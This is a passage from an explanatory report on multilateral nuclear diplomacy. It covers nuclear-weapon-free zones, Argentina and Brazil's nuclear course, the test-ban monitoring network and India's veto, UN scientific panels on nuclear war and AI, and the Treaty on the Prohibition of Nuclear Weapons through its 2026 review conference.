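Two protocols extend the zone's obligations to states outside the region. Under Protocol I, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands keep nuclear weapons out of their territories in the region. Under Protocol II, the five recognised nuclear powers agree to respect the zone, not to help anyone violate it, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Diplomats call this last promise a negative security assurance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such assurance, but all five gave one to Latin America. Britain ratified Protocol II first, in 1969, and the Soviet Union last, in 1979. France and China both ratified it in 1974, 18 years before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

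Four of the five nuclear powers that joined Protocol II qualified their promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) complains that their declarations work as reservations, which the protocol forbids. The United States stated that it would consider a member to have broken the treaty if that member made an armed attack with a nuclear power's help. Britain and Russia have similar exceptions. France and Russia do not accept the boundaries of the zone, which extend far into the Atlantic and the Pacific. OPANAL drafted changes to each declaration and presented them to the four governments, which replied that they did not intend to change anything. OPANAL's members asked again in February 2026. Nobody has asked India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea for the same promise, since Protocol II is addressed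 only to the five countries that had the bomb in 1967.

### The later zones

The South Pacific set up a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1985, Southeast Asia in 1995, Africa in 1996 and Central Asia in 2006. Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, declared itself a single-state zone in 1992. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) counts 120 of the world's 195 countries in these arrangements, although that figure seems to include about ten African states that have signed their treaty but not ratified it. The zones cover most of the Southern Hemisphere.

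The nuclear powers have been slower to accept the later zones than the first. The table shows the position in December 2020, according to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*.

| Zone and year of signature | Who runs it | Recognised nuclear powers that had not ratified the promise of non-use |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean, 1967 | OPANAL, a permanent agency | None |
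| South Pacific, 1985 | Pacific Islands Forum | United States |
| Southeast Asia, 1995 | A commission within ASEAN, the regional association | All five, none of which had signed |
| Africa, 1996 | African Commission on Nuclear Energy | United States |
| Central Asia, 2006 | No permanent body; yearly meetings | United States |

President Barack Obama sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate in 2011 and the Central Asian one in 2015, but the United States has ratified none of them. France and Britain ratified the Central Asian protocol, but according to the Peace and Health Blog (2026), they reserved the right to reconsider with three months' notice if the spread of chemical or biological weapons made it necessary.

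Southeast Asian governments asked the nuclear powers for more than the members of any other zone did. Their zone includes members' continental shelves and the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts, including parts of the South China Sea that several countries claim. A nuclear power that signed would also have to promise not to fire nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it. That would restrict missile submarines, and the nuclear powers object to it. France, Russia and Britain offered to sign with reservations, but the ASEAN governments wanted more time to consider them, and the zone still has no promises from the nuclear powers. Latin American governments accepted flawed promises and have spent decades trying to improve them. Their approach seems better for regions with little leverage, though the exceptions in those promises cover some of the situations in which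 a member might need them.

It is harder to say what the zones have prevented. Samuel and colleagues argue that people underrate them because their successes are things that do not happen. No government in the region deploys nuclear weapons, offers to host them or plans around them, so the question never comes up in a crisis. That is plausible, but several zones came after the changes they might be credited with. France ended its Pacific tests in January 1996 and signed the South Pacific protocols two months later. South Africa dismantled its bombs before Africa had a treaty, and Kazakhstan had returned its Soviet warheads to Russia long before the Central Asian treaty was signed in 2006. In these places the treaties made earlier decisions harder to reverse.

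In September 2026, the five Central Asian foreign ministers marked their treaty's twentieth anniversary by warning about failing arms-control agreements (Asagiri 2026, *Central Asia Marks 20 Years of Its Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone*). The UN is preparing its first full study of nuclear-weapon-free zones since 1975, at the initiative of OPANAL's members.

### Why Argentina and Brazil changed course

Argentina and Brazil both signed the treaty in 1967, then spent two decades developing technology that could have led to a bomb. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, which it revealed in November 1983. Brazil's armed forces ran a "parallel programme" outside IAEA inspection and announced in 1987 that they, too, could enrich uranium. Brazil's air force also drilled a deep shaft at its Cachimbo base that appeared to be for nuclear tests. It is unclear whether either government ever decided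 to build a weapon, but the treaty did not stop them from acquiring much of what they would have needed.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved while generals still ruled both countries, so a return to civilian rule cannot explain how the détente began. In 1979 the two countries settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Brazil also gave Argentina diplomatic support during the 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, which must have made it harder for Argentine officers to see Brazil as the main enemy.

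The more intrusive steps came under civilian governments. Argentina returned to civilian rule in December 1983 and Brazil in March 1985, and in November 1985 their presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. In 1987 and 1988 they visited each other's enrichment plants. Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, but the parallel programme continued under the country's first civilian president. His successor, Fernando Collor, closed the Cachimbo shaft in September 1990, and two months later he and Argentina's Carlos Menem renounced nuclear weapons. In 1991 they created a joint inspection agency, ABACC, and gave up peaceful nuclear explosions, which they had not done under Tlatelolco. Both governments also wanted foreign technology and credit, and American export controls had made secret nuclear programmes more expensive.

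OPANAL gives the treaty more credit. It says that Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined primarily because of amendments to the inspection rules, the last of which its members adopted in 1992. The amendments left special inspections to the IAEA alone. Neighbours had previously been able to demand them through the regional council, and Argentina and Brazil had seen this as a risk to their industrial secrets. The amendments may well explain why the three countries joined, but they cannot explain why the Argentine and Brazilian presidents renounced the bomb, because the presidents had done so before the rules changed.

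Détente and civilian government were probably the main reasons Argentina and Brazil agreed to binding limits on their nuclear programs, with détente starting the process and civilian leaders taking it much further. The Treaty of Tlatelolco gave them terms they could accept. Both had long rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unequal, whereas Tlatelolco has one set of rules for all its members, and Latin Americans wrote it. In their 1990 declaration, Collor and Menem promised to bring an amended Tlatelolco into force, and both countries did so in 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later and Brazil in 1998.

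## Scientific expertise: the nuclear test ban and the UN panels on nuclear war and AI

The non-aligned states tried to get a ban on all nuclear tests into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and failed. The stated obstacle to such a ban was technical. The United States said it could not be sure of detecting underground tests without inspecting Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union regarded inspections as spying. To address this, Sweden, Norway and other states without nuclear weapons began designing a worldwide monitoring network in 1976, together with scientists from the nuclear powers. The network became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force, although explosive testing has almost stopped. More recently, small and middle states have used the UN General Assembly to set up scientific panels on nuclear war and on AI.

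### How to tell a test from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first waves to arrive should lift the ground at every seismic station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the first movement is upwards at some stations and downwards at others. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that in 1958 experts accepted no other way of telling the two apart. The method works badly in practice because background noise often hides the first movement.

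In the 1960s seismologists found a better method, which compares two kinds of waves from the same event. Body waves travel through the Earth's deep interior, while surface waves travel along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce body waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. One American test in the Aleutian Islands measured 3.9 on the surface-wave scale. An earthquake with equally strong body waves would have measured about 6.1. Because the scale is logarithmic, the earthquake's surface waves would have been roughly 160 times larger.

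Many events can be identified as earthquakes by their depth or location, without comparing their waves. In a 1983 study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above, 90 per cent were earthquakes more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. The wave comparison identified the rest.

In 1960 the superpowers discussed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to be about 19 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The limit would have restricted Soviet tests far more than anyone knew at the time. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield with the formula m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where m is the body-wave magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the test site. For the Nevada test site, later research put a at 3.92 and b at 0.81, so magnitude 4.75 means about 10 kilotons. For the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, the values were 4.45 and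 0.75, so the same magnitude means only 2.5 kilotons.

### Why the 1963 ban left out underground tests

Scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear test. Within months, American officials said that new tests in Nevada showed that detection was harder than expected. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

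American physicists also pointed out a way to cheat. Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock up to 300 times less. Trials with chemical explosives supported this idea, known as decoupling, but the shaking fell by less than he had calculated.

The more unexplained events there were, the more inspections the United States wanted. It first asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and later for eight to ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. In 1962 the eight non-aligned states at the Geneva disarmament talks suggested letting an international scientific commission decide which events to inspect. The Western powers refused. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

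Detecting underground tests was a real concern in 1963, but it cannot explain why testing continued for the next thirty years. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 170 posts. Yet six countries went on to carry out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. American military chiefs had agreed to the 1963 treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. They wanted the tests to improve the US arsenal, and they would still have had that reason to test if seismometers had been better.

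### Sweden's group of experts

Government seismologists met occasionally in Geneva to compare results. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that after a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would make no progress without a standing group and a clear mandate. Sweden proposed such a group, and the disarmament committee in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), the non-nuclear and non-aligned states that backed the group wanted to counter the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests.

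The group's task was to specify a monitoring system, which it could do without agreeing on whether there should be a treaty. American seismologists took part from the first session, along with colleagues from countries including India, Egypt, Japan and Canada, and Soviet experts had joined by August 1977. Throughout its twenty years, the group had Swedish chairs and a Norwegian scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal.

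Their first design suited the technology of the 1970s. Each station would measure when a wave arrived and how strong it was, send these numbers by telex over the network that weather services used, and send full recordings only on request. The group tested this design worldwide in 1984. In a second trial, in 1991, stations also sent full recordings, and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. A third trial, from 1995 to 2000, involved more than 50 countries and used a single prototype centre in Arlington, whose reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events. The centre's software and several of its scientists then moved to the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

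Norway's geology was well suited to recording Soviet nuclear tests, so from 1968 the United States paid for a large array of seismometers there, run by a research centre called NORSAR. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a check against American and Soviet test records after the Cold War showed that the array had detected every test. Norway also used the array for diplomacy. In June 1985 it chartered a plane to bring delegates from Geneva to see it, and 84 people from 41 countries attended, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Norway paid for their hotels and meals. The smaller states thus supplied continuity, skilled people and a good location, while much of the money came from the United States.

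When treaty negotiations opened in January 1994, the seismic part of the monitoring system was well advanced. Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, calls the design of the monitoring network the most genuinely multilateral part of the negotiations. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had been in the expert group since 1976, was the main coordinator of the design work. He set out what each option would cost and what it would detect, so that delegations with few experts could follow the choices. The delegations settled on a network that could reliably detect a one-kiloton explosion and would probably detect much smaller ones. It combines seismometers with sensors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material.

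The hardest dispute was with China, which wanted to add satellites and detectors for electromagnetic pulses and to leave out the sensors for low-frequency sound. The final network includes those sensors but no satellites. Negotiators also argued about who would interpret the data. The United States wanted the central data office to publish a list of events and leave the analysis to governments. Developing countries, few of which could analyse so much data, wanted the office to identify at least the events that were clearly natural. The office now helps members to screen out such events, but each government must judge whether someone has cheated.

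By November 2021 the organisation in Vienna had certified 303 of the network's 337 planned facilities. The network has detected all six North Korean tests. Twenty stations picked up the first, a small explosion in 2006, when the system was 60 per cent complete.

### India's veto and Australia's way round it

In 1996 the test-ban talks nearly failed over when the treaty should take effect. Most delegations wanted a flexible rule. Britain, China and Russia would not accept a treaty that could take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan, the three countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had already built a bomb or probably could. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, avoided singling them out by writing a formula that required ratification by 44 named states, all members of the Conference on Disarmament with nuclear power or research reactors. Latin American governments had avoided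 a similar problem in 1967 by letting each country waive the conditions for itself, but the opponents of flexibility in Geneva rejected any waiver.

India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954. By 1996 it wanted the treaty tied to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers refused, and its politicians were calling the text discriminatory. It also objected to being on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, because this put pressure on India to join. In August its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough to bring the treaty into force, and warned that India would otherwise block the text. The chairman kept the list, although he had just reopened the draft to satisfy China on inspections, and India was furious at the difference in treatment.

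The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India could carry out its threat. It vetoed the treaty and then, with Iran's support, stopped the conference from sending even a procedural report to New York. On 22 August, in the last minutes of the meeting, the Belgian ambassador interrupted a speech of thanks to ask that the draft be issued as an official conference document. The president agreed before anyone could object. A few hours later Australia's ambassador in New York, Richard Butler, asked the UN General Assembly to take up the treaty.

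Australia's resolution attracted 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the Assembly, and this support discouraged India and others from trying to amend the text. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to three, with Bhutan, India and Libya against and five abstentions. Forum shifting had clearly succeeded, though some non-aligned governments that voted for the treaty complained that Australia had undermined the consensus rule.

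The move got round India's veto over the text, but India could still keep the treaty out of force. Australia and its partners left the text unchanged, including the list of 44, because they feared that any change would unravel the deal with the nuclear powers. Ghose told the Assembly that as long as the text contained that article, "this Treaty will never enter into force", and thirty years later it still has not.

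### The testing moratorium in 2026

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Johnson notes with some surprise that critics focused on verification, although American negotiators had won everything they considered essential there.

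Governments have mostly behaved as if the ban were in force. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped. Only North Korea is known to have tested this century, most recently in 2017.

The moratorium now looks less secure. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosive tests (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*), since that department does not conduct them. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). No government has openly resumed explosive tests.

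The accusation against China revives the argument over decoupling, or muffling, nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the blast imitated the kind of muffled test China is alleged to conduct. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site only once it is in force. The two governments are discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The monitoring network is also short of money, a problem the European Union raised in August (*EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*,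 The Brussels Times, 2026).

### A panel on the effects of nuclear war

In 2024, Ireland and New Zealand led a General Assembly resolution to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The previous UN study of the subject dated from 1988, and climate models, crop models and knowledge of the world economy had improved a great deal since.

The resolution won 144 votes, including those of China and eight NATO members, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and the United States abstained. Britain argued that everyone already knew nuclear war would be devastating, and that another panel would cost money without making such a war less likely. The devastation is well known in general terms, but a government in Africa or South America that wants to know how many of its people would starve after a war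 in the northern hemisphere needs more detail.

The UN disarmament office's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* sets out the panel's mandate. The panel must examine the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scale, over periods from days to decades. Its remit covers the climate, radiation, public health, farming and the world economy. It has 21 members and first met in September 2025. One of its two deputy chairs is Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. The panel consulted governments and other organisations in New York in April 2026, during the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, and had another session scheduled in Geneva in September. Its report is due in 2027.

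Tomonaga told reporters that the panel hoped to influence the nuclear states, and that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless those states gave up deterrence (The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). Many of the resolution's supporters would agree, but such remarks make it easier for the nuclear states to dismiss the panel's report as advocacy, even if its science is good.

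### The UN panel on AI

In 2024 UN members agreed in principle to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on governing the technology. Costa Rica and Spain guided the talks on the details. The resulting resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025, covers only non-military AI. The panel is to write one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

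The AI panel has 40 members, drawn from every region and chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, consistent with the Trump administration's earlier stance against any attempt by international bodies to govern AI. Americans still serve on the panel, since its members sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

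The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. It released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel sees large possible benefits for science, health care, education and farming, but expects them to be unequal unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills (summarised in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, 2026). On safety, it finds that AI companies carry out many of the assessments of their own systems, and it calls for stronger independent evaluation and common standards (UNRIC's *AI explained*).

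Five days later the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, with the panel's work as one of its starting points. UN members had agreed in 2024 to hold this meeting regularly. Governments use it to compare approaches, but it cannot make binding rules. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

### When shared facts change policy

The test ban is the best evidence that expertise from smaller states can matter, but expertise alone did not persuade the nuclear powers. The expert group had answered most of its questions years before those powers wanted a treaty. They changed their minds when the Cold War ended and when they needed votes to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Because the expert group had already spent twenty years preparing, negotiators could then finish a complicated treaty in under three years. Without that preparation, they might well have missed the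 opportunity, since relations between the great powers soon worsened again.

The group also had several advantages that are hard to copy. It asked a narrow question that measurements could answer. The superpowers' own scientists took part, so their governments could not easily dismiss the results as foreign propaganda. And the trials gave every participant better data on earthquakes and on other countries' explosions.

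Scientific evidence had much less effect where governments disagreed about something other than the science. India vetoed the treaty for reasons unrelated to the seismology. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 even though the treaty provided for a strong monitoring system.

Opponents of the UN panel on nuclear war already accept that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and they argue that this is why deterrence works. A better estimate of the resulting famine cannot settle that dispute. Inter Press Service has reported that some supporters hope wider knowledge of the effects of nuclear war will help revive the reductions that cut the world's arsenals from over 70,000 warheads to fewer than 13,000. The panel's report seems more likely to help non-nuclear states first. They could use it to show how a war between other countries would harm them, much as island states have used climate science.

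The AI panel has a broader, faster-changing subject, so a yearly report will often be out of date on what the newest systems can do. The panel also has no equivalent of the seismic network. A seismologist in Sweden could record a Soviet test without Soviet permission, but an outside scientist needs the company's consent to examine an unreleased AI model. The panel can still give governments without AI experts a common account of the published evidence. To check companies' safety claims, however, it would need access to their models, and the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, voted against the panel's appointment.

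## The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) forbids its members to have or use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. States without nuclear weapons negotiated it in 2017 while all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. By late 2026, 101 countries had signed or joined it, none of them nuclear-armed or in NATO. The coalition clearly succeeded in making a treaty, but it is much less clear whether the treaty affects nuclear-armed states.

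### From a phrase to a pledge

The campaign for a ban grew out of a sentence agreed at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2010 review conference, in which all the treaty's members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Switzerland had pushed for the wording. A few weeks earlier, Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had told diplomats in Geneva that nobody had the means to help the survivors of a nuclear attack. Because the nuclear powers had accepted the sentence, they could hardly object when others asked what the consequences would be.

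In May 2012 Switzerland read out a joint statement on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons for 16 states. By 2015, 159 states had backed a later version. Meanwhile, three conferences gathered evidence on these effects. Norway held the first in Oslo in March 2013, where the speakers were relief workers, doctors and climate scientists rather than arms-control negotiators. The chair concluded that no government or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after even one nuclear explosion. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the meeting, but India and Pakistan attended.

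Norway is an umbrella state, meaning it relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. A new government took office there in October 2013 and gave up the leading role. Mexico took over and hosted the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014. Its chair ended by calling for talks on a binding treaty, which went further than several of the umbrella states attending wanted.

The United States and Britain attended the third conference, in Vienna in December 2014. Speakers covered the risk of accidents as well as the effects of an explosion. Chatham House, a British research institute, had listed 13 occasions since 1962 when someone nearly used nuclear weapons through error or misjudgement. The Austrian hosts knew the conference would never agree on a ban, so they pledged in Austria's name alone to seek measures "to fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons".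 The gap was that no treaty banned nuclear weapons for all states, as treaties did for biological and chemical weapons. Austria then invited others to sign up, and 127 states eventually did, which gave the organisers a list of governments that might vote for negotiations.

*The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (Kmentt, 2021), by an Austrian diplomat who helped lead the campaign, gives much of the credit to this change of subject. A small circle of experts, mostly from nuclear-armed countries and their allies, had dominated debates about missiles and warheads, but any health ministry could discuss burns, radiation and failed harvests. The new framing also let non-nuclear states present disarmament as part of their own security, since a nuclear war between other countries could starve their people.

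The framing probably did not create the majority, though. Every year since 1996, Malaysia had won a General Assembly vote calling for talks on a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons, the first time by 115 votes to 22. Those talks never began because everyone assumed the nuclear-armed states had to be present. By 2014 a growing number of governments were ready to start without them. Kmentt describes a prohibition as the one concrete step non-nuclear states could take by themselves.

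### Moving to a body that votes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed in May 2015, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also needs consensus, had negotiated nothing since the 1996 test ban. The campaign's leaders therefore turned to the General Assembly.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | The Assembly sets up a working group on disarmament law | 138 | 12 | 34 |
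| August 2016 | The working group recommends negotiations on a ban | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | The Assembly's First Committee backs negotiations in 2017 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | The full Assembly confirms this | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | The negotiating conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

The working group met in Geneva, chaired by Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand, and the nuclear-armed states boycotted it. Umbrella states attended and argued for smaller steps that the nuclear powers might accept. By August 2016 most delegates expected to adopt a compromise report by consensus. Australia unexpectedly asked for a vote, apparently to put its opposition on record. Since consensus was no longer possible, the majority added a clear recommendation for talks on a ban to the report and won the vote easily.

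Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then wrote the resolution that launched the negotiations. They were the core group, the few states that draft the texts and recruit supporters for a larger coalition. Whyte's *The Power of the Powerless* names the same six as the leaders of the whole process. They came from Europe, Latin America and Africa, so opponents could not dismiss the plan as one region's grievance, and each could approach its neighbours. They were also hard to accuse of indifference to the spread of nuclear weapons, since Ireland had started the diplomacy that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and South Africa had dismantled its own bombs.

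The opponents were well short of a blocking minority. In December 2016, 113 states voted yes and 35 voted no. Even under a two-thirds rule, 57 no votes would have been needed to stop the majority. The yes vote had fallen by ten since October, mostly because of absences, as the Assembly voted late at night just before Christmas.

Organisations outside government did much of the work on the treaty. The ICRC could speak to any foreign ministry, because governments trust its neutrality and because it had treated survivors in Hiroshima. It supplied evidence and legal argument but could not campaign against particular governments, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) could. Founded in Australia in 2007, ICAN linked hundreds of groups in about a hundred countries. It briefed small delegations that had no nuclear specialist, lobbied in capitals and brought survivors to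 the meetings. It also argued early that a ban was worth having even if the nuclear-armed states did not join. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

### Pressure on the waverers

Shortly before the First Committee voted in October 2016, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper asking them to vote against negotiations rather than abstain, and to stay away from any talks that followed. Abstentions do not count under the Assembly's rules, so only a no vote would weigh against the resolution. In the paper, the United States warned that a ban could undermine the legitimacy of nuclear deterrence and make it harder for allies to take part in nuclear planning or let American forces pass through. That warning is hard to reconcile with NATO governments' public statements at the time that the treaty would be ineffective.

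Nearly all the allies did as the United States asked. The Netherlands abstained because its parliament had demanded that it take part in the negotiations, and it was the only NATO member to attend. On the opening day in March 2017, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with colleagues from about twenty countries and asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would accept a ban.

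The United States kept pressing other countries to stay out of the treaty after it was finished. Sweden had voted for it, and in August 2017 Swedish newspapers reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned that signing would harm military cooperation. Sweden announced in 2019 that it would not sign. A government inquiry had also advised against signing on legal and security grounds, so the warning may not have decided the matter. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of the fifty it needed to take effect, the United States wrote to countries that had ratified, calling this a "strategic error" and asking them to withdraw. None did, and Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification that same month. The United States could press its allies hard because they had military protection to lose, but it had much less to threaten Honduras or Austria with over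 this treaty.

### The 2017 negotiations

The talks took place in New York for about four weeks in total between March and July 2017. The president was Elayne Whyte, the ambassador of Costa Rica, which has had no army since 1948. More than 130 delegations took part, along with over 200 representatives of civil society, including survivors of the atomic bombings and of nuclear tests.

Negotiators usually start from a draft, put brackets around the passages they dispute, and then argue over them. Whyte, the chair, wrote a draft only after delegations had discussed what the treaty should do, and she based it on the points where they converged. This was quick and gave her a great deal of influence. It also helped that those attending already wanted a treaty, so nobody was there to slow the talks down.

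The participating states still disagreed over details. Some delegations wanted to ban the transit of nuclear weapons through members' waters and airspace, or the financing of companies that make them, but the treaty mentions neither. Sweden and Switzerland wanted stricter inspections than other participants would accept. In the final vote, Singapore abstained and the Netherlands voted no, arguing that the text was incompatible with NATO membership, lacked adequate verification and put the Non-Proliferation Treaty at risk. The conference could adopt the treaty over such objections because it followed the General Assembly's voting rules instead of requiring consensus, which would have allowed the Dutch delegation to block it alone.

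### What the treaty prohibits, and how a nuclear-armed state could join

Article 1 forbids members to develop, test, make, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Members also may not host another country's nuclear weapons, which five NATO members in Europe have long done for the United States, or assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids. This last ban troubles umbrella states most. Lawyers debate whether a NATO country could join the treaty and stay in the alliance, but it would have to stop hosting nuclear weapons, planning for their use and asking for nuclear protection. Other articles require members to help people under their jurisdiction who were harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to clean up contaminated land.

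A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and then let an international authority verify their destruction. Or it can join first, take its weapons off operational status immediately, and destroy them under a binding, verified plan. The treaty left the deadline for destruction to its members, who chose ten years at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will's *States parties to the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons adopt strong declaration and action plan at their first meeting*. The treaty text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires a country hosting an ally's weapons to ensure their "prompt removal" and then declare to the UN Secretary-General that it has complied. The members gave such countries 90 days to remove the weapons.

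The treaty gives little detail on how verification would work. Members are to designate a "competent international authority" when they need one, and they have not yet done so. Its drafters thought it pointless to design inspections of Russian or American warheads when neither government was taking part in the negotiations.

### The first review conference

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. When the conference opened, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries.

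Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Agreement is easier there, among states that have all rejected nuclear weapons, than at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences, the last three of which failed to reach agreement. Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and calls nuclear weapons a threat to every state's security. The declaration also asks nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of any decision to use the weapons as they build AI into their command and warning systems.

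The decisions included a work plan for recruiting more members and a voluntary mechanism for international assistance, according to a message from ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). The mechanism is meant to connect countries harmed by nuclear weapons with those willing to help.

The members started work in 2022 on a trust fund to pay for such help, but they have not set it up. In April 2024 the two states leading the work sent a questionnaire to governments, experts and affected communities, according to their report for the United Nations (2025). A meeting in March 2025 agreed only to keep working on the fund, according to *Treaty overview*, a page by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. In 2026 the members passed it to a special committee, which will study how to organise, run and finance it, according to *核兵器は人類の脅威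 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Funding is difficult because the countries that carried out the tests are outside the treaty, so its members, most of which are not rich, would have to pay for damage that others did. The next meeting, under Indonesia's presidency, is in November 2028.

### The dispute over deterrence

Governments that oppose the treaty say that nuclear weapons keep the peace. No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War, and supporters of deterrence think the fear of nuclear retaliation is a large part of the reason. They add that American protection persuades countries such as Japan and South Korea not to build their own bombs. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. On this view, a ban would require threatened countries to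 give up their best protection before they are safe.

The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* quotes Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, as telling the 2022 meeting that "deterrence requires credibility, meaning the readiness to actually use these weapons". If the threat has to be real, it could one day be carried out, and much of the damage would fall on countries outside the conflict. Kmentt adds that many non-nuclear states are in regions as dangerous as Europe. If they don't need nuclear weapons, it is unclear why others do, and if the weapons are a good guarantee of security, it is hard to tell these states not to want them.

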